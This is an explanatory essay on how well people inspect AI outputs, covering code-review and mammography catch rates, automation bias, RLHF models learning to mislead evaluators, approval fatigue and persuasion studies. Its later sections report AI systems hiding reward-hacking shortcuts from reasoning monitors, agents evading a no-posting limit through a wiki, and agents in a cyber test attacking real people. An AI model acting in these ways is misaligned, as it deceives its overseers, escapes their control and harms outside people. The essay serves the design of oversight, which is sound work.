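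Code reviewers find familiar flaws far more often than unfamiliar ones. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them working programmers, about 140 lines of code with a security flaw. One version allowed SQL injection, a common textbook attack in which someone types database commands into a form, and 52 of 80 participants found the flaw. The other version let employees buy a negative number of holiday days, so that the company paid them. Only 14 of 66 found that one, although both flaws come from failing to check what a user enters. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability. Of the 80 people across both groups who had missed the flaw, 60 still could not find it.

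Instructions made a large difference in another experiment, by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022). The code had two flaws, an error log that recorded users' private details and an outdated method of protecting passwords. Without special instructions, 3 percent of participants found the first flaw and 21 percent the second. Among those told to look for security problems, 46 percent found the first and 61 percent the second. A checklist with an item pointing to each flaw brought no significant further gain. A chemist who reads a recipe only to see whether the chemistry works may likewise overlook a passage written to manipulate her, so the laboratory should ask her to check for manipulation as a separate task.

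Experience does not reliably predict who will find such flaws. In an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, which Braz, Fregnan and colleagues cite, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Those who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, as one would expect if the developers differed more in how readily they reported a flaw than in their skill.

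Everyday code review probably catches fewer security flaws than these experiments suggest. *SeRe* (2026), a collection of security-related code reviews, cites a finding that only about 1 percent of review comments in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. It also cites evidence that everyday reviewers often miss SQL injection, the flaw that most participants found in the experiment. Reviewers at work usually check whether the code does its job, and most of the code they read has no such flaw.

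### What a second reader adds

If two readers each catch 70 percent of bad outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a bad output 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time. Together they catch 91 percent, and three such readers catch 97 percent. This assumes that a single flag is enough to stop an output.

Now suppose that nobody can see 20 percent of the faults, perhaps because they depend on a reaction that no chemist on the staff has studied. Each reader still catches 70 percent overall, so she must catch 87.5 percent of the visible ones. Two readers miss a visible fault 0.125 × 0.125 = 1.6 percent of the time, and together they catch 0.8 × 98.4 = 79 percent of all faults. A third reader raises this to 79.8 percent, and no number of readers can exceed 80. In general, if each reader catches a share *c* of all faults and a share *h* is invisible to everyone, *n* readers catch

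(1 − *h*)(1 − (1 − *c*/(1 − *h*))^*n*).

In the example laboratory, giving every output a second reader requires 500 more readers each day. This reduces the number of bad outputs released from 3 a day to 0.9 if the readers' mistakes are unrelated, but only to 2.1 with the shared blind spot.

Breast screening shows which case is more realistic, because two people routinely read each mammogram and the cancers they miss are usually found later. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms for two years. The first reader found 616 cancers, and a second reader, who did not know the first one's verdict, found 82 more. Another 162 appeared before the next screening. Von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, did a similar analysis for 54,808 Danish women.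 *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports on eight radiologists who worked in 28 pairs. The last column of the table shows what each pair would have caught if its members' mistakes had been unrelated.

| | One reader | Two readers | Two readers with unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolen and colleagues | 71% | 81% | 92% |
| Von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues | 66% and 62% | 72% | 87% |
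| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* | 64% | 69% | 87% |

A second reader helped in all three, but only about a fifth to a half as much as one would have if the readers' mistakes were unrelated. Part of the shortfall in the Danish programme came from how readers settled disagreements. They discussed them, and cleared 18 women whom one reader had flagged and who later turned out to have cancer. If either reader's flag had been enough, the pair would have caught 75 percent of the cancers. But the discussions also kept false alarms at the level of the more cautious reader. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, and its false alarms rose from 2,312 to 2,842.

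Most of the remaining shortfall seems to come from cancers that neither reader can see. Assuming both readers were equally good, the formula gives an invisible share of about 18 percent for the Dutch figures and about 22 percent for the Danish ones. Both are close to the 20 percent in the example, but the model is crude. Real tumours range from obvious to nearly invisible, and some of the later cancers had probably not begun to show when the radiologists looked. One known cause of shared misses is dense breast tissue, which hides tumours from every reader. The Danish pairs caught 78 percent of cancers in the least dense breasts and 47 percent in the densest, though the densest group had only 36 cancers.

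Comparing reviewers' flags cannot show a laboratory how many faults they all missed. In a Danish study, one reader flagged 379 cancers, the other flagged 356, and both flagged 301 of the same cancers. An auditor who knew only these numbers and assumed the readers' mistakes were unrelated would estimate the total at 379 × 356 / 301, or about 448, but follow-up found 578. The researchers could find the remaining cancers through a national register, but no such register exists for undiscovered back doors.

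A second reader adds more if she knows different things from the first. Suppose two readers each catch 70 percent of faults, and each has a blind spot that hides 20 percent. Together they catch 94 percent if their blind spots don't overlap, compared with 79 percent if they share the same one. In the study of eight radiologists, two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. A laboratory would do better to pair a battery chemist with a toxicologist than with another battery chemist, provided each can follow the whole recipe.

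Adding more reviewers may achieve little. *SeRe* cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source software projects in which thorough review went with fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers hardly mattered. This could be because reviewers tend to miss the same faults, or because projects assign more reviewers to riskier code.

### Applying these rates to AI outputs

The example laboratory's catch rate of 70 percent is about the same as a single Dutch radiologist's. Those radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, looking for a disease that medicine has studied for generations. Reviewers of AI outputs would have more time for each item, but they would be looking for many kinds of fault, some of them new. The BMJ paper, in which reviewers found a quarter of the planted weaknesses, may be the closer comparison for reviewing a long technical text.

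If each reviewer catches only 30 percent of bad outputs, one reader per output lets through seven of the laboratory's ten each day. Two readers with unrelated mistakes catch 51 percent, and two who share a blind spot covering 20 percent of bad outputs catch 49 percent, so the blind spot makes little difference. At this catch rate, almost any competent second reader is worth having. Choosing readers with different knowledge becomes more important as each reader improves.

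Reviewers of AI outputs will probably miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, since this happens in tasks as different as reading mammograms, spotting road hazards and matching faces. But these tasks all involve looking at pictures or scenes, and following a technical argument may be different.

The greatest difference between these fields and AI review is that most of their faults were accidental, and even the planted ones did not adapt to the inspectors. A model that has learned which faults reviewers notice could produce the kinds they miss, and the share that every reviewer misses would then be larger than any found in breast screening. If all of a laboratory's reviewers missed the same half of a model's bad outputs, hiring more reviewers with the same blind spot would not help it catch that half.

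## How well people check the work of AI systems

The radiologists and code reviewers in those studies mostly worked without seeing a machine's assessment. Reviewers of AI outputs will often see one, from the screening software, an AI assistant, or the model's own description of its work. Experiments on AI outputs show that people can improve on a machine's assessment, but the result depends heavily on which cases they review and what else they are shown.

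### Splitting the work between people and software

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a test of how well people check facts. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini models had given users, and high-quality raters determined whether each was accurate. Participants from Prolific, an online recruitment site, then judged the same sentences using web searches. They spent a little over two minutes on each sentence and were right 75.1 percent of the time. With five or six people per sentence, the majority verdict was right 80.6 percent of the time.

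An AI fact-checker did better, at 87.7 percent. It broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. They used the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as a measure of its confidence, which was a fair guide to how often it was right.

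The software's confidence was 62 percent or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on only 60.5 percent of them, while the majority judgment of human raters was right on 71.3 percent. Jain and colleagues therefore gave those sentences to people and left the rest to the software. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3 percent, better than either achieved alone, although people judged only 15 percent of the sentences.

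Even perfect human raters could have raised the total only to 93.5 percent, because they would read only the 280 doubtful sentences. Those contained about 111 of the software's roughly 236 errors. The other 125 were in sentences it classified with more confidence. The researchers also chose the 62 percent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the threshold might work less well on new ones.

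People working with AI have, on average, done worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found an average loss of 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was 0.54 when the AI alone did better than the people alone, but when the people did better, the combination gained 0.46.

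In one team's experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at one task and better than either alone at another. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, while people who saw the AI's predictions reached 69 percent. At identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

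This explains most of the apparent conflict with the fact-checking result. Over the full set of sentences, the software beat the people, even those who could see its work, as the pooled results would predict. The people were better on the doubtful sentences, so they had something to add there. Jain and colleagues decided beforehand who should judge what. In more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the task beforehand.

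For inspection, it is more useful to compare people with AI help to people without it than to whichever of the person or the AI does better alone, because a laboratory that trusted AI to release outputs by itself would not need reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average person above nearly three-quarters of unaided people. The effect varied widely between experiments, though, and some kinds of help did harm.

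### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and check it less than one otherwise would. In a second round of experiments, Jain and colleagues measured it by showing separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work and having another group work unaided. The table gives the main results for the 280 doubtful sentences, counting only statistically significant changes.

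| What raters saw | Accuracy when the software's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | No change | No change | No change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No change | Better |
| Verdict alone | Better | No change | No change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse | No change |
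| A case for each verdict, side by side | No change | No change | No change |

Raters who saw both the reasoning and the verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the software was right, the highest accuracy of any group. But they did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit. Raters who saw quotations without a verdict had to decide for themselves what the quotations meant. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the software was right. When it was wrong, raters with quotations scored 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. The two opposing cases contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, and raters may have ignored them.

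An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
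|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. A wrong grade also does not always mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to a real product. It is unclear which way the simulation biased the result. A working tool would probably be wrong less than 30 percent of the time, so readers would see fewer bad suggestions but might trust the tool more.

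Later results make it more plausible that experience protects people from accepting AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans the software had marked a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable 63 percent of the time without the software and 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63. Each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, and the software's errors in these scans were all false alarms, whereas the greater danger for a reviewer of AI outputs is software that passes a bad output as harmless.

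Neither seniority nor a warning reliably stops people from accepting wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, Dratsch recommended showing users how confident the system was. In the fact-checking experiments, however, a wrong verdict misled raters when it came with a confidence score but did no significant harm on its own. In the pooled experiments, showing confidence or explanations made no significant difference.

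A laboratory's screening software creates the same risk if it shows the chemist a label such as "low risk, 94 percent confident" before she reads an electrolyte recipe. This is the kind of help that did damage in these experiments. The software can use its score to order the queue without showing her the score.

### Models trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training a model on people's ratings. A separate program learns to predict the ratings, and the model learns to write answers that this program scores highly. Training therefore doesn't penalize the kinds of mistakes that raters overlook, and it rewards a confident tone if raters like one.

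Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They used two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. They hired 35 experienced readers to check the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python checked the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

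After Wen and colleagues trained the models, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. They trained one version of the reading model with ratings collected for the reading task and another with general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. The next table shows how many wrong outputs the evaluators caught on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

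| Task | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% |

In the first of these settings, evaluators were wrong about 58.5 percent of all answers, which is worse than chance. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But its faulty programs were more tangled and tended to pass the simple tests that people wrote, and its wrong arguments contained more convincing invented evidence. If the example laboratory's catch rate fell from 70 to 52 percent, it would release about five bad outputs a day instead of three.

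It is now unclear whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the original code and found that the program scoring the reading model's answers was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model was given passages cut so short that about 86 to 88 percent of them lacked the information needed to find the answer. It therefore could not learn to be correct, and could learn little except how to persuade.

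Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the version with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both the model and the scoring program the full text. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and it no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the passages again, the newer model did not learn to game the scoring, but its accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task but did not retrain that model.

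*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend their design. They said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that hiding the passage imitated people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some force, because their evaluators had passages of about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, and could read only about a fifth of that in three minutes.

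The critique does not challenge the finding that people failed to catch this model's errors, whatever made the model behave as it did. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, which they say has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They dispute how often it happens when paid raters can see the information they need. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger is greatest where raters cannot check the answer. A rater can run a short program, but few could test an electrolyte recipe, so a model's chemistry answers may be shaped more by what sounds right than its code is.

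*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training a model for approval raised both its ratings and its use of misleading language. More than 80 percent of the trained model's answers received the top rating. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. These results do not show how many false answers a careful reader would catch, because they concern satisfaction and wording.

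Keeping release reviewers' verdicts out of training does not fully solve this problem, because the model has already learned from other people's approval and the reviewers probably share many of those people's weaknesses. The model has also had more training in satisfying readers with fluent text and plausible citations than readers have had in doubting such text.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, often stop to ask the user's permission. People who answer dozens of such requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop reading what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it is part of a larger process in which overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

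Workload is one proposed reason that people check the work of AI agents poorly. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, the tools it uses, its reasoning and its results, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People therefore look for shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. As the agent does more of the work, people get less practice at doing it themselves and understand less of what they are approving. If the company that builds the agent also counts approvals as evidence of success and trains on them, the next version may learn to write summaries that are easier to approve.

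The paper contains no new measurements, and its argument is based on research about many kinds of automation. Some of its claims are well supported, such as that people tend to over-rely on machine advice, but the claim of lasting harm has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence that a chemist would lose the ability to find a wrong quantity. The Polish endoscopists' results are consistent with the argument but have other possible explanations.

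The fact-checking experiments offer some contrary evidence. Between the first and third rounds, the accuracy of individual unaided raters rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The raters had been judging AI outputs, some of them with AI help. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, although the better raters may also have been more likely to return. The difference may be that raters had to judge each sentence, whereas a permission request requires only a click. Each person also worked for only hours across the rounds, not years.

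Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. The second is that better displays and records will solve the problem. They reply that these help, but that a tired person reads explanations badly too. The third is that better-aligned models will need less oversight. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on tired overseers' preferences could make the models worse.

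They are mostly concerned with people who use an agent and oversee it at the same time. They recommend separating those roles, as inspection before release does. They also suggest having people review finished work as a whole instead of interrupting them at every step. A reviewer who reads 20 complete outputs a day already works this way, but she could still start approving work without checking it if managers split the outputs into hundreds of small approvals to speed up the queue.

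People may not check an AI system's work even when the system requires them to approve it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026, *Usable Is Not Enough*) built CoSLR, a system in which AI agents help researchers survey the published literature on a topic. It stops at three points, where a person must approve the search plan, the choice of papers and the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 users rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Thirty-five percent gave a high rating and 30 percent a low one. Users who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust it more.

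This was a survey of attitudes, and it did not measure whether users skipped any checks. Some may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three they had just made. Nearly 70 percent said they would prefer more chances to intervene by hand, so most did not seem indifferent. A more useful finding is that users could pass each checkpoint with one confirmation. Islam and colleagues propose requiring more effort where a mistake would matter most, such as opening a cited source or checking particular claims against it. A chemist might have to enter the safe temperature limit from a reference book before releasing a recipe, which she could not do by habit.

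### Help that shows evidence

Despite these results, AI can still help reviewers, for example by finding in seconds a relevant passage that would take a person an hour to find. The help becomes dangerous when the AI also does the judging. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant, in which case the human adds nothing.

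In the fact-checking experiments, showing people quotations without verdicts avoided this. Jain and colleagues ran that version again with more raters per sentence, and the majority verdict was right on 84.5 percent of the doubtful sentences. Using those verdicts for the doubtful sentences and the software's for the rest brought accuracy over the whole set to 91.3 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could participate again.

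By the third round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters shown the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score did worse than they would have alone. A trained reviewer is probably more like these practised raters than the beginners, so the laboratory would have to keep testing whether its tools still help and withdraw those that don't. The experiments also measured accuracy on single sentences, and accuracy combines caught faults with false alarms, so the results don't show how much the tools would raise the catch rate for a four-page recipe.

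Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own verdict before they open the AI's findings, so that the AI's opinion doesn't become their starting point. Reviewers may still defer to the AI when they revise that verdict. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed their grade because the AI output showed something they had missed. But when they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If the laboratory logged both verdicts and the reason for any change, it could distinguish corrections of missed findings from deference to the AI.

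A harder problem is that the assistant may miss the same faults as the system under inspection. Let *a* be the share of bad outputs in which the assistant finds the fault. If reviewers catch a share *p* of those and a share *q* of the others, their overall catch rate is

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

The numbers in this example are invented, but they follow the pattern of the fact-checking results. A reviewer catches 70 percent of bad outputs unaided. Evidence from the assistant raises her catch rate to 85 percent when the assistant has found the fault and leaves it at 70 percent when it hasn't. A verdict from the assistant has a larger effect, raising her catch rate to 95 percent when the assistant is right and lowering it to 40 percent when the assistant says that a bad output is fine.

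| Share of faults the assistant finds | Catch rate with evidence | Catch rate with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 79% | 73% |
| 30% | 75% | 57% |
| 10% | 72% | 46% |

Verdicts from an assistant help a reviewer more than evidence does if the assistant finds nearly all the faults. If it finds less than about 55 percent of them, a reviewer given verdicts would do better with no help. Evidence is safer because its benefit shrinks towards zero as the assistant finds fewer faults, but doesn't become a loss. This depends on the evidence being honest, since an assistant that selected only reassuring quotations would in effect be giving a verdict.

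The share *a* is likely to be lowest when the assistant is a copy or close relative of the model that wrote the output. A model that wrongly classes a solvent as safe will recommend it in a recipe and fail to flag it in a review. The errors of people and AI models seem to differ more. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because people and models made different kinds of error. That supports keeping a person in the process, but it doesn't show how much one AI model's errors differ from another's.

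A laboratory can roughly estimate how well the assistant finds faults by running it on known bad outputs from the laboratory's own records. The estimate will be too high if the assistant helped find those outputs, because the records would then contain few of the faults it misses. The laboratory should therefore use cases that reviewers caught unaided, or that were discovered only when somebody tried the recipe.

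## How outputs get past reviewers

A reviewer's catch rate covers only the outputs she reads. Harmful outputs can also reach recipients because nobody sent them for inspection, because the harm isn't visible in the text, because they persuaded the reviewer to approve them, or because somebody pressed her to release them. Making reviewers better at spotting faults does little to prevent most of these failures, and each needs its own precautions.

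### Outputs that never reach a reviewer

Suppose the chemist must present her battery results on Friday, and on Thursday afternoon her electrolyte recipe is still waiting for review. She could ask a colleague whose team is exempt from review to run the request again, or she could use a commercial chatbot whose outputs nobody inspects. She would probably be thinking about her deadline and wouldn't consider either option a security breach.

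If a share *u* of bad outputs bypasses inspection and reviewers catch a share *c* of the bad outputs they read, they catch *c*(1 − *u*) of the total. With a catch rate of 70 percent and one bad output in five bypassing inspection, the laboratory catches 56 percent and releases 4.4 of its ten bad outputs a day instead of 3. If training raised the catch rate to 90 percent, the laboratory would catch 72 percent, barely more than the 70 percent it would catch without the training if everyone followed the rules.

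Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often staff do this under a deadline. In most documented cases, someone with authority instead let a model act without a check. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models open internet access for its cyber tests and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. On July 28, 2026, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 for the company's model Claude Mythos 5. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

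Outputs can also get past reviewers through a channel that nobody realized could carry them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, whose task allowed them to look things up online but not to post anything. They got around this limit and left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, where they asked one another for answers and shared results. A laboratory that inspects only finished answers would have missed these posts. To catch them, it has to treat everything the model sends out as an output, including its requests for information.

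The laboratory can detect some gaps by counting. If the model produced 10,000 outputs and the log holds 9,700 verdicts, the laboratory should find out what happened to the other 300. Counting will not reveal that the chemist used an outside chatbot, and the best way to discourage that is to shorten the wait for review. If 25 of the 500 reviewers handled only urgent requests, together they could read 400 a day and still be free a fifth of the time, so most urgent outputs would not wait long. Each team would need a fixed allowance of urgent requests, because otherwise teams would soon mark everything urgent.

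### Harm that reading cannot reveal

An electrolyte recipe can be correct in every quantity and still produce a battery that swells after 200 charges. If no chemist could have predicted the swelling, adding more reviewers would not help. The precaution is to limit how widely people can use an output until they have tested it. For example, a reviewer could release the recipe for ten test cells and withhold it from production until those cells have worn out.

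Other faults appear only across many outputs. Suppose a model should recommend two equally good suppliers at the same rate, but recommends one of them 60 percent of the time. Each recommendation is reasonable on its own. A statistician would need about 200 of them for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. If 100 of the laboratory's 10,000 daily outputs recommend a supplier, the laboratory produces that many in two days. But each of the 500 reviewers sees such a recommendation only once every five days, and would need more than four years to see 200. A single post from the German wiki might also have looked like an ordinary question. The laboratory therefore needs a few analysts who search the log for patterns instead of clearing individual outputs.

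Reviewers can learn more if they also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An OpenAI paper from March 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, found that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, training can make the reasoning less informative.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

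Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

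At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was worth reading. Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to withhold an output, though its absence is a poor reason to release one. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other kinds of penalty than Google's can cause the same problem. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour led a model to take shortcuts while writing as though it were really solving the task. Models may also give bad reasons for what they do. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications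 were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who took the written reasoning at face value might have concluded that the attack was an honest mistake.

Reviewers may soon have less reasoning to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique for working outside the usual step-by-step thinking. If part of the reasoning never becomes text, reviewers can judge only the output and what happens when people use it.

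### Influence on the reviewer

The AI-box games are the best-known evidence that a machine could persuade a guard to release it. Yudkowsky devised them to settle an argument about whether people could keep an AI in sealed hardware because a guard can always say no, or whether a far more intelligent machine would make the guard want to let it out. In 2002 he played the machine twice in a private text chat, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they held out. Both let him out, McFadzean after about four hours, as Yudkowsky (2002) recalled in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*.

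After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for future ones. The machine's player may not offer real money or make real threats. The guard has to keep talking for at least two hours and may not consult friends. If the guard tests something the machine has supplied, such as a cure for cancer, the machine's player decides how the test turned out. Neither player may reveal anything but the result. He explained in another message that people who read the transcripts would tell themselves they would not have been convinced.

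The secrecy also means that nobody can check why the guards gave in. One of them might have thought, for instance, that a win for the machine would make people take the danger seriously. Two games are a small sample, and both were between humans with little at stake. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played since, and one wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. But such accounts are a biased sample, because a surprising defeat is more interesting to write about than two hours of refusals.

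The games also leave out the failure that matters most for inspection. Under the rules, the machine does not win just because the guard accepts a complicated blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. A reviewer who released that blueprint would have failed completely, even though nobody had asked her to free the AI. Her position is otherwise easier than the guard's, because she doesn't have to answer the machine and can stop reading whenever she likes.

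Experiments on persuasion provide better evidence, though none tested release reviewers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold 600 short online debates, half of them against GPT-4 and half between two participants. In half of each kind, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

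With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.2 percent, compared with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. Without it, the increase was 21.9 percent and could have been due to chance. People who received the information did no better than people who didn't. The published paper also reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the information, but that result came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the advantage from having the information at 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, so the experiment cannot show whether the information helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

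A much larger study found that it helps a little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about a political issue, and measured how far their opinions moved on a 0-to-100 scale. The next table shows how much various changes added to the average shift.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
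|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a later one | 3.50 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

One proposal is to keep the model from knowing who reads its outputs. In these results, models without personal information still shifted opinions by 8.5 points, so withholding it would remove only about a twentieth of the effect. Replacing the conversation with a written message would remove about a third. Smaller studies had similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader, although Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress in *Reply to Teeny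 and Matz* that later models might do better. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people heard an AI assistant argue against an expert's recommendation on a matter they knew nothing about, and the neutral assistant, which did not tailor its case, was the most persuasive.

Hiding the reviewers' names is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and makes bribery and blackmail harder. But a laboratory should give higher priority to keeping reviewers from chatting with the model. If a reviewer needs a step explained, she can send the output back for a clearer version and have a colleague review it.

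Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive setups, the models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

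A text packed with claims is hard to review even if most of them are true. Suppose an output makes 22 claims and a reviewer has time to check five. She has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one false claim if seven of the 22 are false, but only a 23 percent chance if one is. The laboratory can limit output length and require the model to leave out claims that the recipient does not need. Reviewers can also record which claims they checked so that a second reader can check others.

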